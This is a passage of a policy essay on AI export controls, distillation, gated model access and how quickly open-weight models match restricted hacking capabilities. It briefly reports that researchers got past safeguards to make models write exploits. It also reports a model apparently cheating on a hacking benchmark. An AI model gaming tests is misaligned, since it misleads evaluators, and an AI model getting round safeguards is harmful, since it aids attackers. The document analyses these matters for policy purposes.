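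The US government restricted offshore rental on November 19. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million on an official scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

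Companies responded quickly. That same week, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its suppliers to halt server shipments while it adapted to the tighter rules. But the government had left this route open for four years after its first controls on advanced chips.

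### Did the chip controls work anyway?

The controls probably made a large difference despite the smuggling. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and would have had about 6% without smuggled chips. Smuggling therefore increased China's supply by half. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

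It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused, because the more than tenfold gap in compute spending between Anthropic and its smaller Chinese rivals partly reflects how much more money Anthropic had. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even without export controls, they could not have matched the American companies' spending from their own revenue.

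Prices are better evidence that the controls themselves matter. Bloomberg estimated that the rent in the disputed Moonshot documents was about 350% above the American rate. If the documents are genuine, each dollar bought less than a quarter of the computing power it would have bought in the United States. A company that could buy chips freely would have no reason to pay that much.

### Export controls on a model

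In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to AI models directly. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop providing them to any foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

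#### Why did the government act?

The letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

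Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones such as its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could do so too, and could also find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order withheld from foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already offered.

News reports suggested other reasons. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* says the administration was concerned that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Either concern would be a better reason for restricting Mythos than the Amazon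 report was for withdrawing Fable.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies, a power it had apparently never used. But customers use Claude on Anthropic's servers without receiving a copy, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. Lawfare suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

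#### Why nationality was a poor test

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of goods with serial numbers. The June order partly contradicts this. A model that runs only on its developer's servers also has an effective chokepoint, and Anthropic closed it by midnight, within seven hours of receiving the letter. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone instead of blocking only some users.

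That would have been difficult even with a passport check for every account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many requests come from a customer's software rather than directly from a person. An American bank's programming tool may send requests from staff in several countries through one account. The bank would have to check each employee's nationality and block some employees from its own tools. A passport also doesn't show whether its holder is working for someone else or reselling the access.

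The government soon stopped relying on nationality. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. He replaced a rule about individuals with a list of trusted organisations, the design Anthropic had used for Project Glasswing in April. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

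Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

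The suspension prevented anyone from collecting new answers from Fable for over two weeks, but it couldn't recover the answers people had saved in the first three days. It also stopped defenders from using the models. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

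### When encryption was a munition

During the June dispute, the security researcher Peter Girnus noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the encryption controls of the 1990s, had generally failed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The comparison is useful because encryption software consists entirely of information.

Until 1996, the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Software for foreign customers commonly used 40-bit keys, so an attacker had to try at most 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, keys. Americans could use 128-bit keys, which had too many possible values for any computer to try them all.

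In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet despite the export restrictions. Federal officials investigated him for three years, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters published the program's source code as a printed book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the software. Programmers in other countries meanwhile wrote strong encryption software of their own. The government abandoned most of the controls in January 2000.

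Export controls on encryption did affect what ordinary people used. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, gave its foreign users a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by one of these keys in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A determined user could get something better, but most people kept the software they had. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use export-grade encryption.

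Domain gates carry a similar risk of burdening the wrong people, because honest users accept the weaker fallback model while people collecting outputs to train other models look for a way around the gate. The comparison with PGP is imperfect, though, because anyone with a copy of PGP could run it on a home computer, whereas someone with a collection of Claude's answers still needs skill and chips to turn them into a working model.

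### Chips, weights and outputs compared

The three things that governments and developers try to control differ in what a leak gives away.

| | Chips | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | The full price of a new chip, plus the smuggler's premium | Almost nothing; K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each | Almost nothing once someone has paid for the text |
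| Traceability | Serial numbers, customs records and site inspections | A copy shows which model leaked, but usually not who leaked it | A watermark may show which model wrote the text, but not which account collected it |
| Result of one leak | A little more computing power for one user | The complete model, for anyone with enough chips to run it | Training data that any number of developers can reuse |

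These differences change how strict a control has to be. If inspectors stop 90% of smuggled chips, the buyers get only a tenth of what they wanted. But if a company stops nine out of ten attempts to steal its model's weights, the thief who succeeds still has the entire model and can give it to everyone else.

Outputs are closer to weights in this respect. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba between May and July 2026, Alibaba would still have had 15 million, more than six times the number of examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A developer needs to collect enough answers only once, because further copies of a training set don't help a model that has already learned from it. Chip controls, by contrast, can keep working after years of leaks because developers keep needing more and better chips.

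Rare answers are an exception. If a restricted model is the only one that can complete a certain kind of attack, a collector may need thousands of examples and find only a few dozen. Blocking 90% of those could make a real difference.

US policy has focused on the easiest of the three to control. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the list of controlled exports, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule on chip rental formally removed the entry for model weights.

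### Does distillation undercut the chip controls?

Chip controls do very little to stop a company from copying a rival's model by training on its answers. Denying chips to a Chinese company may therefore seem pointless if it can buy the results of American computing for a few million dollars. Collecting the answers requires no AI chips, and fine-tuning on them doesn't take many. At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot documents would hold 256. The Allen Institute used the same number of older chips to fine-tune each version of Olmo 3.

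Pretraining a model takes much more computing than fine-tuning it on another model's answers. For a model of a given size, with the same chips running at the same speed, pretraining on Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would take about 340 times as long as fine-tuning on Olmo 3's 45.2 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning took 36 hours, so the pretraining would take nearly a year and a half.

Reinforcement learning takes additional chips, and so do the experiments companies run to find out which methods work. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Once a model is finished, its developer needs chips to answer customers' requests. Moonshot mainly wanted this kind of capacity when it approached European data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

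A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that distillation can replace some of the work that takes up a share *f* of a company's computing budget, and makes that work *k* times cheaper. The company then needs this fraction of its original budget:

$$C = (1-f) + \frac{f}{k}$$

If distillation cuts the computing power needed for half of the work to a fifth, *C* is 0.6. A company that had a tenth of the computing power it needed would then have a sixth. If the saving applied to all of the work, the company would have half. Nobody has published a good figure for *f*, which depends on the company's strategy. For example, using a smaller student model would raise *f*, because it takes less computing power to run as well as to train.

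If Epoch AI is right that the overall saving is several-fold but not tenfold, distillation weakens the chip controls substantially but doesn't make them useless. Distillation also mainly helps companies catch up. To overtake the developer of the model it distilled, a company has to find the next improvement itself, which takes experiments and the chips to run them. Meanwhile, the leading companies can train on their own models' outputs, including the full reasoning they hide from everyone else.

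Kimi K3 is a poor test of the argument that distillation has made export controls irrelevant. If Moonshot had the banned chips that Kratsios described, they would explain some of K3's success, and less of it would be due to distillation. The chips would also be evidence that the controls leaked.

Chip controls offer much less protection for a single restricted skill. A group that wants a model to write exploits can download K3 and fine-tune it instead of pretraining its own. Since distillation saves most on narrow skills, a few hundred rented chips might be enough if the group could get good examples. That is below the threshold in the November rule, which wouldn't apply at all to a group outside the countries the rule covers.

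## How many months have capabilities stayed out of general reach?

Open-weight models have recently taken about three to seven months to match the leading closed ones. Claude Mythos Preview's lead has been at the long end of that range. In October 2026, six months after Anthropic restricted access to it, the best open-weight model was still slightly worse at hacking, and apparently none had caught up by early December. The restriction may explain little of this lead, because open-weight models were at least as far behind in hacking before developers began restricting access to whole models.

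### How to measure a lag

For any score *s* on a test, the lag is the time between two dates:

$$\text{lag}(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

Here *t*<sub>open</sub> is the release date of the open-weight model that scored *s*, and *t*<sub>closed</sub> is the date when a closed model first scored at least *s*.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. The model scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The first closed model on Epoch AI's list to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025 and scored 153.5. The lag in this case was 153 days, or about five months.

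Small errors in a score can change the estimated lag a lot, because closed models improve in jumps. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. If it had scored four points higher, its first match would have been GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, and the lag would have been about two and a half months. Both scores are within Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

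Estimates of the average gap vary less. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the state of the art by three months in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the gap at four months for January to May 2026. The difference between the two estimates is too small to show that the gap is growing.

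Epoch AI also gave the gaps in points, 7 in October and 8 in May, but these aren't comparable because it recalculated the index in between. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 on the October list and 147.3 on the May one, although the model hadn't changed. In October, Epoch AI compared the 7-point gap to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, which was less than 3 points on the May scale.

### The estimates so far

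| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability since January | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
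| 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7, counted back from October |

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That average is probably longer because it includes years when Chinese companies were further behind and Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models.

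The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its range of 4 to 7 months on two kinds of test. On a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, partly because it has only a few such networks.

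The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new. Its lag there must have been more than seven months.

#### Counting from the right date

Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months for hacking counts back from October 2026, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some time, so it is not a lag in the sense defined above. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165.

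Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first closed model on Mantell and Stewart's list to score 160 or more. It came out on April 7, so the lag at GLM-5.3's level was a little under five months, measured to the release of the weights.

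Counted this way, the lag in hacking is about the same as K2.6's five-month lag in general ability, and not much longer than the four-month average. Kimi K3 had a shorter lag in general ability. Its score of 158 in July roughly equalled that of GPT-5.5, which came out three months earlier.

### Has any open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 has come closest, matching the Mythos models on one well-known test but falling short on the harder ones. Where no Mythos Preview score is available, the table uses the score for Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers only modestly better.

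| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hacking index | 160 | 165 (Preview) |
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78% (Mythos 5) |
| CyScenarioBench | 23% at most | 29.2% (Preview) |

The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 come from ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), and the ExploitBench score for Mythos 5 comes from Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*.

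The tie on CyberGym is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. In this test, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 old software flaws and has to crash each program. Epoch AI thinks the leading models are close to the highest possible score, because some descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Models near that limit will score about the same even if one is much better. On ExploitBench, where the leading models still have room to improve, GLM-5.3 was more than 20 points behind.

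CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, consists of long attacks, and a run counts only if it completes the whole attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 finished three of the 13 scenarios at least once. Even if it had succeeded on every attempt at those three, it would have finished only 23% of its runs. Irregular still called GLM-5.3's result the strongest it had seen from an open-weight model.

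Anthropic sounded less reassuring about its own head start. On September 29, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models Anthropic had worried about in April "have now arrived". It found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close but not equal.

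How long exploit writing stayed out of general reach therefore depends on how closely another model must match Mythos Preview. If an attacker only needs a model that can write complete exploits, the restriction lasted less than five months, but if they need Mythos Preview's full ability, it had lasted at least six and a half months when Mantell and Stewart published their scores on October 23. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro the next day, but it measured the model's exploit writing on its own benchmark, so the result can't be compared with Mythos Preview's.

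The answer also depends on the version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Some of the first published tests used the early version. GLM-5.3 was only two points behind GPT-5.5, so it nearly matched the early version.

Mythos Preview may have been little better than other AI tools at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. After the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had checked their code with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3 and its testers found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, but such totals depend heavily on how much code people search and how much they spend.

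#### Was this faster than expected?

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. It drew a straight line through the best hacking scores since early 2025 and calculated when the line would reach Mythos Preview's score. The leading closed models set that line, so the estimate doesn't measure the lag before open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models usually run some months behind the line. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the line, one would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027.

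GLM-5.3 was well ahead of that schedule. The best closed models rose from 157 to 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index between March and October, about two points a month. At that pace, an open-weight successor to GLM-5.3 would have made up the missing five points by mid-November. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests, so the five-point gap is uncertain.

Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would need another 6 to 12 months, and that still looks about right. Zhipu's chief executive promised a Mythos-class GLM before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

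Closed rivals caught up more quickly. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point* repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. But 16 days after Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored only three points lower on Epoch AI's index. By October, GPT-6 Astra had passed Mythos Preview by six points.

### Do the lags show that gates work?

Developers restrict hacking more than any other subject, so a longer lag in hacking than in general ability would be some evidence that restrictions slow others down. The evidence for a longer lag is mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability, where it matched GPT-5.2, but only four months behind in hacking, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6.

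Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's programme for verified users also came too late to have caused the lags of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released in 2025. The lag then shrank to between 4 and 7 months. Closed models did refuse some hacking requests in 2025, which may have contributed to the early lags, but those refusals were much less strict than the later restrictions.

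A long lag can occur even when access isn't restricted. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on this test too, although nobody restricts access to this ability. Developers also have little reason to train for such a test, whereas they do train for the well-known maths and programming benchmarks, so the short lags in general ability may partly reflect that training. If so, seven months may be closer to the real lag in hacking and many other areas.

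Open-weight developers may simply have put less work into hacking until recently. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and said that "scaling post-training is all we did", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 launched only two months after GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to write exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because Zhipu narrowed the gap so much in two months without a new base model, the gap probably owed a lot to developers' priorities.

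The best evidence in favour of gates is that one blocked Zhipu when it tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking before releasing GLM-5.3. But Zhipu turned to another American model instead, and there is no way to tell how much sooner GLM-5.3 would have arrived, or how much better it would have been, with Fable's answers.

A fairer test would follow two skills in the same models, one restricted and the other not, from before the gate until well after it. If the lag grew only for the restricted skill, the gate would be a likely cause. Too few strong open-weight models have come out since April for this comparison to be reliable. AISI measured its lags against models from before April, and it warned that they do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

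### What a lag leaves out

A published lag starts when a company releases or announces a closed model, but the capability exists earlier. The true technical gap is therefore longer than the published one, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy's blog. Open-weight developers also finish their models before releasing them, which offsets some of the difference. The announcement is often the better starting point for judging access restrictions, because outsiders could neither use the capability nor copy its outputs before then.

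SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, tried to track the gap over several years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Models from 2026 all look equal on a test that was hard in 2024, so the gap seems to vanish.

Models may also remember test material from training. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, because the model could compare the altered program with the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so recall inflates the scores of both open and closed models and may not distort the lag between them. However, the scores may overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar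 software.

A model with published weights may still be too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes at least 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and fits on a single server with eight H100s.

Few attackers need to buy that server, because they can rent one or pay a hosting company by the token. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token run at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Researchers at Epoch AI spent around $1,000 on computing for each working attack that GLM-5.3 built against the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

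Hardware therefore adds little delay for a criminal group with money to spend, but more for someone who wants to run everything at home, where no hosting company can see it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

### A simple model of durability

A capability can become generally available because its outputs leak or because somebody else develops it. The following model separates the two. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

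$$D = \min(R,\; A + L)$$

*D* is the number of months the capability stays restricted. *R* is the time other developers need to build and release it without the gated model's outputs. *A* is the time until enough outputs have escaped to teach the capability to a student model, and *L* is the time to train and release that student.

Suppose that *R* is seven months and *L* is three. The table shows what happens as the gate gets better at holding outputs back.

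| Months until enough outputs escape (*A*) | Release of a student (*A* + *L*) | Capability stays restricted (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 15 | 7 |

If a model's outputs leak immediately, the capability stays restricted for three months. Each month that access controls prevent a leak adds another month, up to four. Preventing a leak for longer doesn't extend the restriction, because by then other developers have built the capability independently.

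A gate can add at most *R* − *L*, which is four months in this example. If *R* were four months, even a perfect gate would add just one. Extending *R* takes other measures, such as restricting chips or keeping training methods secret.

The model leaves out some important complications. If several companies have the same capability, *A* depends on whichever one guards its outputs least well, as Zhipu's switch from Fable to another American model shows. *R* must also refer to a developer that makes the capability generally available, so OpenAI's restricted hacking models don't count.

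Leakage can also be partial. Permitted answers about programming may not teach a student model to write exploits, but they can speed up its developer's own work on exploits. That shortens *R* even if no restricted answer leaks. A domain gate, which allows such answers, would then preserve less of the delay than a whole-model gate.

#### The missing numbers

*L* is the easiest of the three inputs to guess. Zhipu took two months to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and Moonshot took 14 weeks to go from K3 to K3.1 Pro. Two or three months therefore seems realistic for a company that already has a strong base model, although neither company has said how long any training on rivals' outputs took.

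For models on general sale, *A* can be very short, since MiniMax switched to collecting outputs from a new Claude model within a day. Nobody knows how long *A* is for a restricted tier. A group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day, but they apparently took nothing that would teach another model to hack. Nobody has established how many restricted answers it would take to do that.

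The most important unknown is *R*, the lag without distillation. The estimates above all come from a period when companies were training on each other's outputs, so they may already include the effect of distillation. For example, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu didn't respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

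The published lags fit two explanations equally well. A measured lag of five months could mean that outputs leaked after two months and a student model took another three. In that case *R* might be nine months or a year, and tighter access restrictions could add a lot of time. The same lag could also mean that Zhipu would have reached the same capability without any American outputs, so tighter restrictions would have added nothing.

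If OpenAI passed Mythos Preview without using Claude's outputs, a company with its money and chips needed at most about six and a half months to do so. Zhipu and Moonshot have far less of both, so their *R* is probably longer. Measuring it would require an open-weight developer of similar size that could show it had kept other models' outputs out of its training data, which is getting harder as those outputs spread across the web.

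## Is a delay of some months worth having?

A delay of some months is worth having if people use it to fix what attackers would otherwise exploit. In 2026 they fixed some of it. Large companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws in their own products and quickly repaired at least some. But by November, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn, and nearly all of them exploited weaknesses that ordinary precautions would have closed. A few months would be worth less against a biological threat, because much of the defensive preparation takes years.

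### Stopping the spread, or preparing for it

Gating a dangerous capability can give people time to prepare before it spreads, but it won't keep the capability from spreading for long, because open-weight models have been matching closed ones within months. Supporters of gating often conflate delaying the spread with preventing it.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for preparing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep misusable AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to the models.

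Toner objects that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching any particular level of ability gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. Toner therefore distinguishes "frontier targets", which concern whoever has the best models, from "fixed-capability targets", which concern everyone who can do some specific thing, such as help a novice hack a power grid. To hold back a fixed capability, a government would have to watch more and more people, as each would need less and less computing power. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces of uranium in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

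The alternative is to treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when almost anyone can get it. Better forecasts and later open releases both lengthen the buffer. Toner supports modest delays for this reason and objects only to making them permanent.

Differential access means giving defenders a capability before attackers have it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* uses the term for Project Glasswing.

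A rough calculation separates the benefits of delay and preparation. Suppose that without a gate, a capability would cause harm *h* in each of the next *T* months. A gate postpones the harm by *D* months, and preparation in that time lowers it to *h*′ a month. The gate also costs *c* a month while it lasts, because honest people go without the capability. The net benefit is

$$B = hD + (h-h')(T-D) - cD$$

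Suppose a capability would cause $10 million of harm a month over two years, and a gate delays access for the first five months at a cost of $2 million a month. The gate is worth $40 million if nobody prepares during the delay and $135 million if preparation halves the later harm. Most of the benefit in the second case comes from the preparation, which keeps reducing harm after the gate has stopped working. But *h*′, the monthly harm after preparation, should reflect only preparation that would not have happened without the gate, which is hard to measure.

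### What preparation requires

Preparation helps only if someone does it, it reduces the harm, and it takes less time than the delay. Fixing software flaws can meet these conditions. A fixed flaw normally stays fixed, and everyone who uses the program can install the same fix.

A delay of some months is long enough to deal with a single flaw. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The industry usually publishes the details about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install it. The whole process takes about two months, well within the nearly five months between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can write complete exploits. But thousands of flaws take much longer, because the same few people have to deal with them all.

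Toner also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools with the best models available, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. These measures would take longer than patching but would also help against flaws nobody has found yet.

Biological defences are harder to build in a few months. Toner, writing as a non-expert, sketches several, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A company that makes DNA could start screening its orders within months, but vaccines take much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months, a record, from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and researchers have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine for decades.

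A five-month gate on a biological capability would therefore mainly provide the delay itself, the *hD* in the formula. That could still be valuable, since one attack might kill a great many people. The gate may also hinder defenders less than it would in computer security, because stockpiling masks doesn't require a restricted model.

Forecasting a capability can add more preparation time than restricting access to it. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Anyone who started preparing then has had well over a year.

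### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

By May 22, 2026, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

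Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that when companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software, those repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public figures.

The figures for open-source software are easier to check, because Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. The May figures come from the dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from Cornelißen and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

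| Date | Suspected flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by the dashboard | Fixed, by the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| September 8 | 26,153 | – | – | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The dashboard is the better measure of repairs because it counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls the result "a staggering failure", but it uses the smaller number from the ledger.

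Anyone could download a comparable tool once Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and the September figure is the closest to that date. If the dashboard's count was then about three times the ledger's, as it was in November, maintainers had patched around 600 flaws by around the time of the release.

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. The number reported but not patched nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At about three patches a day, clearing that backlog would take about four years.

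The real backlog is smaller, because many projects asked for unchecked reports, some of which are wrong. The curl project, for example, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. Severity ratings are also unreliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. In May, Anthropic had a fair answer, since the usual 90-day deadline had not passed for most of the flaws. That answer is much weaker now, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch in November.

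#### Would a longer gate have helped?

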